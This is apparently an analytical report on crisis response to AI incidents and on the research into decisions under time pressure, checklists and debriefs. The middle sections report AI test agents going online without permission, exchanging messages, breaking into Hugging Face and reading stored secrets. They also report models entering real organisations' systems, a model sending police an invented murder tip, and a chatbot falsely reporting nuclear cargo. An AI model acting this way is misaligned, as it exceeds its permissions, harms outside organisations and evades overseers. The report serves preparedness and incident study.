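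Knight had also had a warning from a rehearsal the previous October. One trading desk was still using data from a weekend disaster recovery test when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send faulty orders. The lesson it drew covered only the last accident, unlike GridEx's advice to "coordinate better", which was so vague that no one could tell when it was done.

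### The Chinese ship

Knight's staff had a real emergency and misread its cause. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces began responding to an emergency that did not exist. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN on 18 September. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, relays this sequence:

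1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.
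4. Commanders sent up aircraft, and armed personnel prepared to board the ship.
5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation.

It is unclear how much time was left. Mehta (2026), in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*, says only that officials found the error "shortly before the planned operation". Aircraft were already in the air, so officials probably had hours at most.

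The deadline may have been partly the military's own choice. A cargo ship travelling at 14 knots covers about 340 nautical miles a day, so if this one was 1,000 nautical miles from port, officials had about three days to check the report before it arrived. If it was about to dock, they had much less time. AFP notes in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) that CNN did not say where the ship was going.

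Neither Schuler nor AFP explains why officials took the closer look, and the reason matters more than the number of hours. Officials may have been following a rule that someone must check the original intelligence before any boarding, in which case the safeguard worked, though very late. But if the check happened only because one sceptical officer asked a question, the next false report might get through.

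Automation bias may explain why the analyst believed the chatbot, but it is a weaker explanation for why the report's readers believed the claim. The report was in the usual format, which apparently made the claim look like normal intelligence work. Labelling the claims that came from an AI would have taken almost no effort and would have shown readers what to check. CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

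The evidence for all this is thin. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and only two of them described the boarding party. These accounts include no official confirmation or denial, because the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to AFP.

The claim that the episode "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, even argues that it could have led to human extinction. Boarding the ship would have been a serious provocation, but China could have responded in many ways short of war. Biddle more convincingly points out that the episode happened under direct human supervision, while most public alarm was about AI systems acting by themselves.

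### Three alerts at OpenAI

The public alarm was largely about incidents in which AI companies' models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. In the most serious, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem for weeks, as the timeline in the technical report from OpenAI shows:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
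|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw AI agents exchanging messages and going online without permission | The leaders of incident response still didn't understand the significance of the messages in early July |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to agents in a test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | A second alert, and signs that someone had taken control of an internal system | Responders took the system offline and fixed weaknesses, and tests resumed on 7 July |
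| 11–13 July | No sign of the break-in at Hugging Face | Tests continued |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public notice of a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A third alert, at 12.03 UTC | Responders began stopping the tests at 17.37 |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and went public the next day |

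About eight and a half days passed between the first theft of data from Hugging Face's systems and when OpenAI began stopping the tests. Only five and a half hours, less than 3 percent of that time, came after the third alert, so an exercise that opened with that alert would have skipped nearly all of the delay. Those last hours still mattered, because during them the agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) also reports this.

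Hugging Face's security team had already detected and stopped the intrusion by the time the two companies compared notes, according to OpenAI (2026), so OpenAI's response didn't end the harm to Hugging Face either. The third alert came from the agents' activity on OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI might have taken even longer to notice if the agents had left those systems alone.

Hindsight makes the decision on 27 June easier to criticise, but the responders had more than a raw alert at the time. They had already traced it to agents that were moving through the network in a way nobody had intended, which must be much rarer than an ordinary false alarm. Pausing the test would have meant losing only some research time. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". On-call staff can't stop work for every alert. If one alert in 200 is serious, halting the test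 every time would cause 199 needless halts for each useful one, which would be worthwhile only if missing the serious alert did more damage than all of those halts.

Staff acted forcefully on 5 July, but it wasn't enough. They treated the problem mainly as a set of weaknesses in one piece of software and fixed the ones they had found. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. The staff who had seen the agents' messages knew things that might have made the leaders more cautious. A halt gives people time to find the cause, but if they find only part of it, restarting can be as dangerous as the original decision to continue.

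OpenAI says it is now writing escalation thresholds based on severity and naming who decides to pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Those are the right decisions to cover. A drill could check whether an engineer working at night would use the new rules.

For three days after OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face, each company had only part of the information needed to identify the source of the attack. Hugging Face knew that somebody's AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI had the agents' files. When they compared evidence on 20 July, they found the same stolen credentials and the same outside account in both investigations. They then attributed the attack in less than a day, whereas RAND's players struggled with attribution for a whole turn. OpenAI had first asked whether it was a victim, and a company that asks only that is unlikely to discover that it is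 the source.

### Evidence in the files at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes this review, which began on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in the company's files for about three months.

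Anthropic notified the affected organisations on Monday 27 July, three days after it identified the incidents. It could reach only two of the three before publishing its findings on 30 July, and neither had noticed anything. A company that discovered such an incident at night would have the same trouble reaching someone and less time to do so.

The first search also missed an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth case, from January, in records that the search had not covered. Staff found those records in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incident of similar or greater severity. Outside review therefore helped before the reviewers reached any conclusions, because it made the company assemble its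 evidence properly.

In a smaller incident on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was being tested on randomly chosen web pages when it sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police probably heard somewhat earlier than the public, who learned of the tip on 9 October, 83 days after the model sent it.

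The tip did little harm because the police system flagged it as spam and nobody passed it on to investigators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police still called the two-month delay in warning them "unacceptable", with some reason. If the tip had reached a detective, most of the wasted work would have happened in the first few days, and the warning would have come too late to prevent it. A legal reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have made the company discover this one sooner.

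This kind of incident may also be harder to detect than a break-in. Filling in a web form is normal behaviour for an AI agent, and the test's instructions didn't forbid it. An alarm designed to detect stolen passwords could easily miss it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the tip and similar cases had minimal impact, and that the company has notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. The company has also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

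### Before the meeting starts

The incidents divide the time very differently from most exercises:

| Incident | Before anyone in charge recognised it | From recognition to a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | 89 minutes of unread emails | About 45 minutes |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | About 8 days after the break-in began | 5½ hours |
| Anthropic's earliest case from the first review | About 3 months | Less than a day |

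Nearly all of the AI companies' delay came before they recognised the problem. Knight's entire loss, by contrast, came after senior staff could see that something was wrong, so detecting the problem faster after 9.30 would not have been enough without a rule for disconnecting the router.

These cases probably exaggerate how slow detection usually is, because incidents that somebody missed are more likely to become public. If an engineer notices a fault and fixes it within ten minutes, there is no regulator's order or company technical report about it.

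Even so, most exercises leave out this stage. The Robot Insurgency, FlowGPT and Cygnus scenarios all open with the harm well under way. Cyber Storm partly includes it, because organisations have to discover parts of the simulated attack for themselves. Starting late makes sense when the players are cabinet members, since they don't monitor server alerts. But it means that a government could rehearse its response many times without learning that the meeting would be called a week late.

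Testing the earlier stage requires different players, mainly the engineers and analysts on duty. An AI company could insert a realistic but harmless warning among the ordinary alerts at 3am on a Sunday and measure how long the warning takes to reach someone who can stop the model. It should also insert warnings that don't justify a halt, because a team that halts the model at every warning would do perfectly on the first test but soon be ignored.

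The Chinese ship incident suggests a different change to exercises for senior players. In most tabletop exercises, they can safely assume that the emergency is real, because they were invited to respond to one. An organiser could occasionally base the briefing on a false report and leave the original intelligence in a folder that players have to request. This would work only if it were rare. Players who expected a false report would ask for the folder every time, while real officials who received a routine-looking report during a war might not.

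## What experiments show about deciding under time pressure

Officials checked the intelligence about the Chinese ship only when aircraft were already in the air. CNN's account doesn't show whether haste was the reason, but experiments have found that people tend to check less when they have less time. But more time doesn't always help, because people facing an unpleasant choice can deliberate for hours without deciding.

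### Less time, fewer facts

Quick decisions are usually less accurate because evidence takes time to collect. Suppose an investigator is working out whether a rogue AI agent caused an attack. Each clue takes ten minutes to check and points to the right answer 60 percent of the time, and she picks the answer that most clues support. If the clues are independent, she will be right 60 percent of the time after one clue, 73 percent after nine (an hour and a half) and 85 percent after 25 (just over four hours). The early clues improve her accuracy most, so losing an hour does more harm in a two-hour crisis than in a ten-hour one.

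AlQahtani and colleagues (2016) measured this loss of accuracy among doctors in *Does Time Pressure Have a Negative Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy?* They asked medical residents to diagnose written cases and told a randomly chosen group that they were behind schedule. Those residents spent about a third less time on each case, and their average accuracy score was 0.33 out of 1, compared with 0.51 for the others.

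People in a hurry also look at less information. In *Information Prioritization Underpins the Flexible Expression of Social Preferences Under Time Constraints*, participants made quick choices about dividing money and could look up two pieces of information before each choice. In one game, they averaged 2.17 look-ups when they took about 2.2 seconds and 1.39 when they took about 1.1 seconds. Halving the time cut look-ups by only about a third because people also worked faster.

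When people must decide quickly, which information they ignore may matter more than how much they ignore. According to *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions*, earlier research by Wright found that people under significant time pressure considered fewer features of each option and relied more on the negative ones. A minister choosing between two shutdown plans might therefore compare only their worst outcomes.

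*The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions* reports that people under high time pressure sampled less information but took about as many risks overall as people under less pressure. They took more risks in some conditions, such as when the possible payoffs varied little. We should therefore expect short deadlines to make decisions less informed, but not necessarily more warlike.

### Falling back on familiar responses

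Danger may have effects separate from those of a deadline. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argue that threatened people and organisations become rigid. They take in less information and rely more on what they already believe, while authority moves to fewer people at the top. They then do whatever they have practised most. This can work well against a familiar threat but is dangerous against a new one. For example, a government might treat rogue AI agents like human hackers and wait for a ransom demand that never comes.

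Their paper draws a theory from earlier research on individuals, groups and organisations but does not test it. Gladstein and Reilly (1985) tested it in *Group Decision Making Under Threat* with 24 groups playing a management game. Threatened groups did use less information, but control did not shift to fewer people. The crowded conference calls in the Denver plague exercise also don't suggest that a small group took charge.

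Threat can also make people erratic. People playing a gambling game in a threatening virtual environment switch choices more often and respond more to short-term rewards than people playing in a neutral environment. The evidence that threatened people use less information is therefore stronger than the evidence that they always fall back on an old routine.

### Why fire commanders can decide quickly

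Experienced people can sometimes decide well in under a minute. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire commanders about 156 decisions. They found evidence that a commander had compared options side by side in fewer than 12 percent of those decisions.

Gary Klein's explanation is the recognition-primed decision model. A commander recognises a familiar kind of fire and has a sense of what to watch, what to expect and what usually works. He imagines carrying out the usual response. If he foresees a problem, he adjusts the plan or thinks of another, and he acts on the first one that seems workable. This is fast because he considers one plan at a time.

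Recognition also helps a commander notice when he has misjudged the situation. Klein describes a lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire that did not die down as it should have. The house was also strangely hot and quiet. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed because the fire was in the basement beneath it.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets two conditions for trusting expert intuition. The situation must contain regular patterns, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Firefighting often meets both because a commander attends many fires and soon sees whether the water is working.

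A new kind of AI crisis meets neither condition well. No official has contained dozens of rogue AI agents, and an official who wrongly blames China for an attack may not find out for months, if ever. Officials may still feel confident, but Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right.

Some parts of the response will be familiar, however. An engineer who has disconnected hundreds of faulty servers probably has good instincts about disconnecting another, but not about what the agents will do next. Even a sound instinct can fail when a new problem resembles an old one, as it did when Knight Capital's staff removed the newest code from their servers.

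Experienced experts also differ in how well they judge information. *Situation awareness and habitual or resting bias* (Catherwood, 2022) studied 19 fire commanders who each managed two complex simulated fires, a year apart. Some accepted too little information and tended to miss things, while others accepted too much and tended to believe false things. A government that relies on one experienced adviser might want to know which mistake that adviser usually makes.

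### When nobody commits

Decision inertia differs from putting off a choice, because people remain hard at work on the problem without ever committing.

Alison, Power and colleagues (2015), in *Decision inertia*, studied decisions under time pressure in a two-day simulation of a plane crash over a city. The 194 participants came from 14 agencies, including the police, fire and ambulance services and the military. The researchers analysed who communicated with whom and what they said, and five experts reviewed the critical turning points.

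Inertia occurred when a decision had no deadline, involved several agencies and lacked a clear overall goal. In those conditions, agencies talked less with each other and more internally, and looked for information they didn't need. The FlowGPT cabinets faced similar conditions, with several ministries and no agreed threshold.

More time doesn't always end inertia, because missing information is only part of the problem. For *Redundant Deliberation about Negative Consequences*, Power and Alison interviewed 31 British police, fire and ambulance commanders about difficult decisions. The commanders wanted to save lives but also to avoid causing further harm. Sending firefighters into a building might get them killed, but holding them back might leave the people inside to die. With an extra hour, a commander may learn which is more likely, but also has time to imagine more ways for each choice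 to go wrong.

Commanders also worried about what would happen to them afterwards. One recalled thinking, "Am I going to be professionally embarrassed by this?" Others feared criticism from colleagues, legal trouble or damage to their organisation's reputation. More facts about the emergency would do little to remove these fears.

Delay can do more harm than choosing the worse plan. Suppose a commander expects one of two plans to lead to ten deaths and the other to eleven, but doesn't know which is which, and each hour of delay adds three deaths. Spending an hour to find the better plan would save at most one life, fewer than the three lost by waiting. If the plans could instead lead to no deaths and twenty, an hour's investigation that identified the better one could be worth the delay. Commanders therefore need to consider whether the information they are waiting for could improve their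 decision enough to justify the wait.

An article for the British Psychological Society, Fradera (2015), *How time pressure improves decision making in emergencies*, reports that when an issue in the simulation needed more than two agencies, success was more likely if there was a sense of time pressure. The title implies that time pressure was the cause, but the simulation does not prove that deadlines reduce inertia, because Alison and colleagues did not assign them at random. The issues with deadlines may have been easier, or so obviously urgent that everyone agreed on what to do.

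Researchers can measure the delay between choosing an option and committing to it more precisely in a simpler setting. *Police Perfection* uses a computer test in which participants hear about an emergency and choose between two actions. The software records when they last click on an option and when they submit it. If someone settles on an option after 40 seconds but submits it after 100, the commitment time is 60 seconds. Organisers of an AI exercise could record when a group first favours a shutdown and when it gives the order. They could also randomly give some groups a deadline.

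### What only one person knows

Groups often make poor use of what their members know. Suppose four advisers must decide whether to switch off a suspect AI system or leave it running under close watch. All four know the same two reasons to leave it running, and each also knows a different, equally good reason to switch it off. Each adviser therefore knows more reasons to leave it running, although the group as a whole has four reasons to switch it off and only two to leave it on.

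Psychologists call it a hidden profile when the information favoring the best option is scattered among a group's members. Stasser and Titus (1985) introduced the experiment in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, where groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83 percent of groups chose the best candidate. When that candidate's strengths were scattered among the members, fewer than a quarter did.

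Later experiments have found the same problem. In *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information.

One reason is probability. If each adviser has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 76 percent chance of coming up, compared with 30 percent for a fact known to only one. On average, the group hears 1.5 reasons to leave the system running and 1.2 to switch it off. The discussion therefore favors leaving it running, which is the wrong choice, even though no one is withholding information.

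More time could help here. If a longer meeting raised each adviser's chance of mentioning a fact to 60 percent, the group would hear an average of 1.9 reasons to leave the system on and 2.4 to switch it off. But the extra time helps only if advisers use it to bring up new facts. Advisers who already know they agree may spend the extra hour repeating the reasons they share.

Most tabletop exercises avoid this problem by briefing everyone together, which real organisations can't do. At OpenAI, one team saw the agents' messages weeks before the incident response leaders understood what they meant. To test for it, an exercise would have to give players different facts before they met.

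### A president with fifteen minutes

Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt built a virtual-reality simulation, the Nuclear Biscuit, to study decisions with a much shorter deadline. The player acts as the US president. An alarm sounds, a military officer leads the president to a secure facility, and a clock counts down from 15 minutes. Strategic Command warns that unless the president decides in time, the United States will lose all its land-based long-range missiles. D'Agostino (2022), in *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker*, reports that the president then receives three recommended attack options, the mildest of which would cause 5 million to 15 million casualties.

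Weiner and Kütt collected data from September to December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. They recruited Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. The project's public descriptions don't include the number of participants.

Two-thirds of participants launched nuclear weapons, even when warned of uncertainty or a possible false alarm, according to a summary of an interview with Weiner by Riles, in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*. ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'* quotes Kütt as saying that most people picked an escalatory option and "only very few decided not to respond". These accounts don't quite match, because the third who didn't launch are more than "very few". Kütt was describing the participants so far, and later ones may have been more restrained. Some may also have neither launched nor explicitly decided not to, for example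 by letting the clock run out.

The deadline is a little misleading, because the United States could still retaliate with its nuclear-armed submarines if it lost its land-based missiles. A president could therefore wait to see whether the attack was real, but an adviser demanding a decision before the deadline makes waiting look like failure.

The results don't show how much of this was due to the deadline. The public descriptions don't mention a comparison group with, say, two hours to decide. Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of the *Nuclear Biscuit* sessions and follow-up interviews for planned release in December 2025. Other researchers could use them to see whether players asked about waiting and what they were told.

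### The list of options

The choices may also have depended on the options the president saw. In a separate survey experiment, Weiner tested whether people choose differently when told outright that the president can decide not to launch. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that more people declined to launch when the list included that option. Some of them would otherwise have chosen the strike with the fewest casualties. A president can always refuse, but Weiner thinks someone in a crisis may not consider refusing.

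Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, give figures for a related effect. They asked 2,957 American adults about an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. Respondents could continue the war or end it sooner with a nuclear strike on a city. Half were told that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and half that it would kill 2 million. Later, everyone could choose between the ground war and either strike:

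| Strike in the first question | Chose a nuclear strike at first | Chose either strike when offered both |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% |

Support for the smaller strike rose sharply among people who had first seen the larger one. Some of them described the smaller strike as a bargain or a lesser evil. But some of the rise may reflect consistent preferences. A person who would accept 100,000 deaths, but not 2 million, to save American troops should refuse the larger strike and accept the smaller one.

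The final column is harder to explain that way. Both groups ended up with the same three options, yet 40 percent of the people who had seen the larger strike first chose a nuclear strike, compared with 32 percent of those who had seen the smaller one first. The gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance, so the order apparently mattered. An adviser who presents an extreme plan and then a milder one might win support that the milder plan would not have won alone. Adding the larger strike for people who had first seen the smaller one, by contrast, hardly changed total support for nuclear use.

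Respondents in this survey had no deadline, so a list of options can influence people even when they aren't rushed. The effect may be stronger when people have less time to think of something that isn't on the list, but neither survey tested this. RAND could test a version of it by adding "take no action for two hours" to the options it gives half of its groups and seeing how many choose it.

### Minutes and hours

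The evidence on short deadlines covers very different timescales. Participants in the money games had a second or two, players in the Nuclear Biscuit had minutes, and emergency workers in Alison and colleagues' simulation had two days. Six hours is more than 20,000 times the average decision time in the fast version of the money game.

When a decision must be made within minutes, one or two people usually have to choose from responses they already know or that somebody has prepared. Recognizing the situation and the list of options matter most, and they have little chance to find the colleague who has the missing fact. A police commander who described chasing a moving crowd told Power and Alison that "by the time you’ve made a decision about something the circumstances have changed." In that position, a good decision may be useless if it takes ten minutes.

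When officials have hours to decide, they can call experts, test a theory about the cause and bring in other agencies, but they are then more exposed to group problems such as decision inertia and hidden profiles. In *Rural hospital incident command leaders’ perceptions of disaster preparedness*, hospital leaders say they have more time to gather information and deliberate when an accident is farther away. They could use that time to learn how many patients are coming, or use it up discussing whether to declare a disaster.

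A crisis lasting hours can leave the person in charge with only minutes to decide. Suppose a government has six hours to stop an AI system from spreading. Officials take two hours to understand the alert, two to assemble the right people and 90 minutes to agree on options. The president then has less than half an hour to decide, because the engineers need time to carry out the order. The president may see three options on one page and know nothing about the ones that staff rejected.

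People facing the same deadline also differ in how much pressure they feel. *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* cites a distinction by Ordonez and Benson between a time constraint, which is a deadline, and time pressure, which is the stress of coping with it. Six hours may feel like plenty to an engineer who restarts servers every week, but far too short to a minister who has never heard of the system. Power and Alison's commanders said that time seemed to pass faster in an emergency than it really did, which increased the pressure.

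### From students to senior teams

The students who chose a student president had no experience of the task and nothing to lose, so the experiment is a poor guide to how often a cabinet would choose badly. The underlying problem is more likely to apply to cabinets, because a fact known to one minister has fewer chances to come up than a fact known to ten. Specialist roles may make this worse, since the energy minister and the head of intelligence are supposed to know different things. But colleagues who know one another's roles also know whom to ask.

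Experience helps senior teams most with work they have done often. A cabinet secretary may have years of practice running meetings or reading a foreign government's intentions, but almost none judging whether an AI system has copied itself. The secretary may make that judgment more like a student than like an experienced fire commander.

Single decisions by individuals are a weaker basis for predicting how a whole crisis will unfold. *Group processes and interoperability* notes that research on strategic decisions in emergencies has focused on how individuals think, though relations within and between groups also matter. A group can correct one member's mistake, but its members can also all wait for someone else to act. A crisis also involves a series of decisions, so a team may recover from a poor first choice if it looks for signs that the choice was wrong.

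An average can also hide large differences between people. Slovic and colleagues measured punitiveness by asking about the death penalty, immigration and other subjects. The most punitive respondents were almost five times as likely to support a nuclear strike as the least punitive. A survey average can show that the options matter, but it can't predict one president's choice.

Low stakes probably distort some results more than others. People in an experiment can fail to mention a fact whether or not lives depend on it, but they don't face an inquiry or the loss of their job. Power and Alison give this as a reason to interview commanders about real incidents instead of relying on simulations. If fear of blame is a major cause of inertia, exercises will tend to understate the inertia. In interviews, though, commanders may remember their reasoning as more orderly than it was.

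Experiments with experts can close some of the gap, but they involve a trade-off between realism, engaging play and analytical usefulness, according to *Wargames as Data* (2023). The paper's example is the game on cyberattacks and nuclear command, whose designers gave up real countries and a live opponent for the sake of analysis. Researchers could therefore compare teams' plans but not see how well the teams would have coped if those plans had failed.

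## Which preparation measurably helps

People look at fewer facts when they are rushed, and may still fail to commit when they have plenty of time. Preparation might help with both problems, but claims that it works may rest on participants' reported confidence, better performance in simulations, or fewer deaths in real emergencies. Confidence is easy to measure, but people can feel ready when they are not. Evidence from real emergencies is rare, so most of the best studies use simulations. The evidence is good for crisis checklists, fairly good for debriefs, modest for if-then plans and thin for exercises themselves.

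### Checklists for rare emergencies

Cardiac arrests and massive bleeding are common in the operating rooms of large hospitals, but any one surgeon or nurse may rarely face them. When such an emergency happens, the team has minutes to recall steps its members seldom use.

In 2013 Arriaga and colleagues tested whether written checklists help operating-room teams in a crisis. Seventeen teams from three institutions worked through 106 simulated crises. Each team had checklists for a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and relied on memory for the rest. Teams missed 6 percent of lifesaving steps with checklists and 23 percent without them.

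Missed steps add up over a whole emergency. If a crisis calls for ten such steps and the misses are independent, a team working from memory would complete all ten about 7 percent of the time, compared with about 54 percent for a team with a checklist.

Each team worked both with and without the checklists, and every team did better with them, so differences in skill between teams can't explain the result. The researchers also adjusted for the effects of practice and tiredness. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* (2023) describes two other simulation studies with similar results. In a mock intensive care unit, checklists raised the number of key items completed from 7 to 9. On a mock surgical ward, they reduced the share of critical steps that staff missed from 33 to 10 percent.

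These results all come from simulations. Real crises are too rare and unpredictable to study easily, so there is much less evidence on whether crisis checklists save patients.

### What happened when Ontario made checklists routine

Researchers have measured deaths among real patients for a different kind of checklist, which staff go through at every operation. A 2009 study of the World Health Organization's 19-item version found that the in-hospital death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent after hospitals introduced it. Thousands of hospitals adopted it, and from July 2010 Ontario, Canada, required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist.

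*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after the hospitals adopted checklists. The rate of death in hospital or within 30 days of surgery fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, and the complication rate fell from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. Chance could plausibly explain both decreases.

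The checklists may still have had an effect. If the fall in deaths was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 later operations. The data are compatible with anything from a 20 percent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 percent increase, but they rule out a benefit close to that in the 2009 study, where deaths fell by nearly half.

Poor use of the checklists is one possible reason. Hospitals reported using them for at least 98 percent of operations after June 2010, but those figures were self-reported. Ontario didn't require formal team training, though nearly all the hospitals ran an educational programme. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist for only 39 percent of operations. The odds of death there fell only for patients whose checklists were fully completed, but those patients may have been healthier to begin with,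 since staff have less time to fill in a checklist when a patient is already in trouble.

Experts still disagree about routine checklists. According to *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*, the international evidence that the WHO checklist reduces deaths is substantial and robust. Either way, Ontario is a poor test of crisis checklists. A routine checklist mostly covers things staff do every day, for patients who would nearly all survive anyway, while a crisis checklist supplies steps that people may not remember.

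A playbook for an AI emergency, such as the one CISA published, is closer to a crisis checklist. The Ontario result is a warning against judging whether playbooks work by counting the companies that have one, because that count doesn't show whether the engineer on duty opens the playbook in an emergency.

Doctors also know a good deal about which steps save a patient in cardiac arrest, but there is no comparable experience with rogue AI agents. *Simulation-based randomized trial of medical emergency cognitive aids* warns that choosing the wrong checklist may affect a team's performance, and early in an AI crisis people may not know which one they need. A checklist for software faults might well have led Knight Capital's staff to the same wrong repair. The safest items for an AI checklist are therefore actions that are worth taking whatever the cause, such as saving the activity logs and calling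 the person who can shut the system down.

### Eighteen minutes of debriefing

After an exercise or a real event, a team can discuss what happened and plan what to do differently. Researchers call this discussion a debrief or an after-action review. The after-action report is a separate, written document.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* The average debrief took about 18 minutes. A session counted as a debrief only if it had participants work out lessons for themselves, covered specific events, drew on more than one source of information, and aimed at improvement instead of judging people.

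Debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations, which Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe as about 25 percent. Their percentages match a gain in rank, not a percentage increase in scores. An average team that debriefs would do better than about 75 percent of teams that don't, instead of 50 percent.

The true benefit of debriefing may be somewhat smaller. Without three unusually large results, the average falls to 0.54. Studies with objective measures averaged 0.58, compared with 1.07 for studies that relied on people's ratings. Many of the studies didn't assign people at random, so some groups that debriefed might have done better anyway. Forty of the 46 samples came from simulations, although the six from real settings had a similar average of 0.56.

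Keiser and Arthur's *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the after-action review (or debrief)* (2020) covered 61 studies and found a larger effect, 0.79. According to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child welfare agencies, that figure combines several kinds of outcome, including attitudes such as satisfaction and confidence. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted only performance, so their lower figure is a better guide for a crisis team. The two analyses probably share many studies, so the second is weaker independent confirmation of the first.

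They disagree about how to run a debrief:

| | Tannenbaum and Cerasoli | Keiser and Arthur |
|---|---|---|
| Who should lead? | Debriefs with a facilitator did much better, but only two samples had none | Team debriefs did best when the team led its own |
| Do recordings help? | Video and similar aids made little difference | Objective records of the event consistently helped |
| Does a fixed structure help? | Probably, but almost every debrief had one | Yes in the military, but not in health care |

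Organisers can be fairly confident that a debrief is worth holding, but not about who should lead it. The student trainees in Vykopal and colleagues' exercises wanted longer debriefs, but Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found no clear link between length and benefit in the studies that recorded length. Making sure a short debrief still happens when an exercise runs late is probably more important than making the debrief longer.

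These studies mostly measure whether participants do better afterwards. They don't show that a department will hire staff or buy equipment because of what someone said in a debrief. Governments can fall far short on that follow-through, as Britain did when it left work unfinished after Exercise Cygnus.

### Linking a response to a trigger

People often leave a debrief with a resolution such as "escalate faster next time". They may be more likely to follow through if they tie the action to a specific cue, for example, "If a second alert arrives before we have explained the first, I will phone the duty manager." Psychologists call this kind of plan an implementation intention.

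*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* reports that Gollwitzer and Sheeran's early work found a medium to large average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. In *The when and how of planning* (2025), Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer later combined 642 tests and found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the outcome.

Across those 642 tests, if-then plans had an average effect size of 0.36 overall and 0.27 for changes in behaviour, according to The Behavioral Scientist's *implementation intentions*. One method of correcting for bias reduced the overall figure to 0.15. An effect size of 0.36 means the average person with an if-then plan would do better than 64 percent of people without one. That share falls to 56 percent at 0.15, only slightly above the 50 percent expected if plans had no effect.

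The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure success. Presseau and colleagues' analysis of health behaviour, cited in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions*, found effects of up to 0.77 when people reported their own behaviour, but no more than 0.37 when researchers measured it objectively.

Much of this research is about individuals pursuing goals in health, work or relationships, whose circumstances are very different from those of a cabinet in an emergency. A few experiments on groups are more relevant. *Planning and Performance in Small Groups* describes earlier studies in which if-then plans helped groups make informed decisions in hidden-profile tasks. In another study, such plans led groups to invest less in a failing course of action. Knight's staff could have prepared a similar plan: "If the router is still sending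 bad orders after five minutes, then we disconnect it."

Sheeran and colleagues found larger effects when people rehearsed their plans and strongly wanted to reach the goal. A tabletop exercise is a convenient place to rehearse them. Each player could write one if-then plan at the end, and the organisers could run a short drill six weeks later to see who follows theirs.

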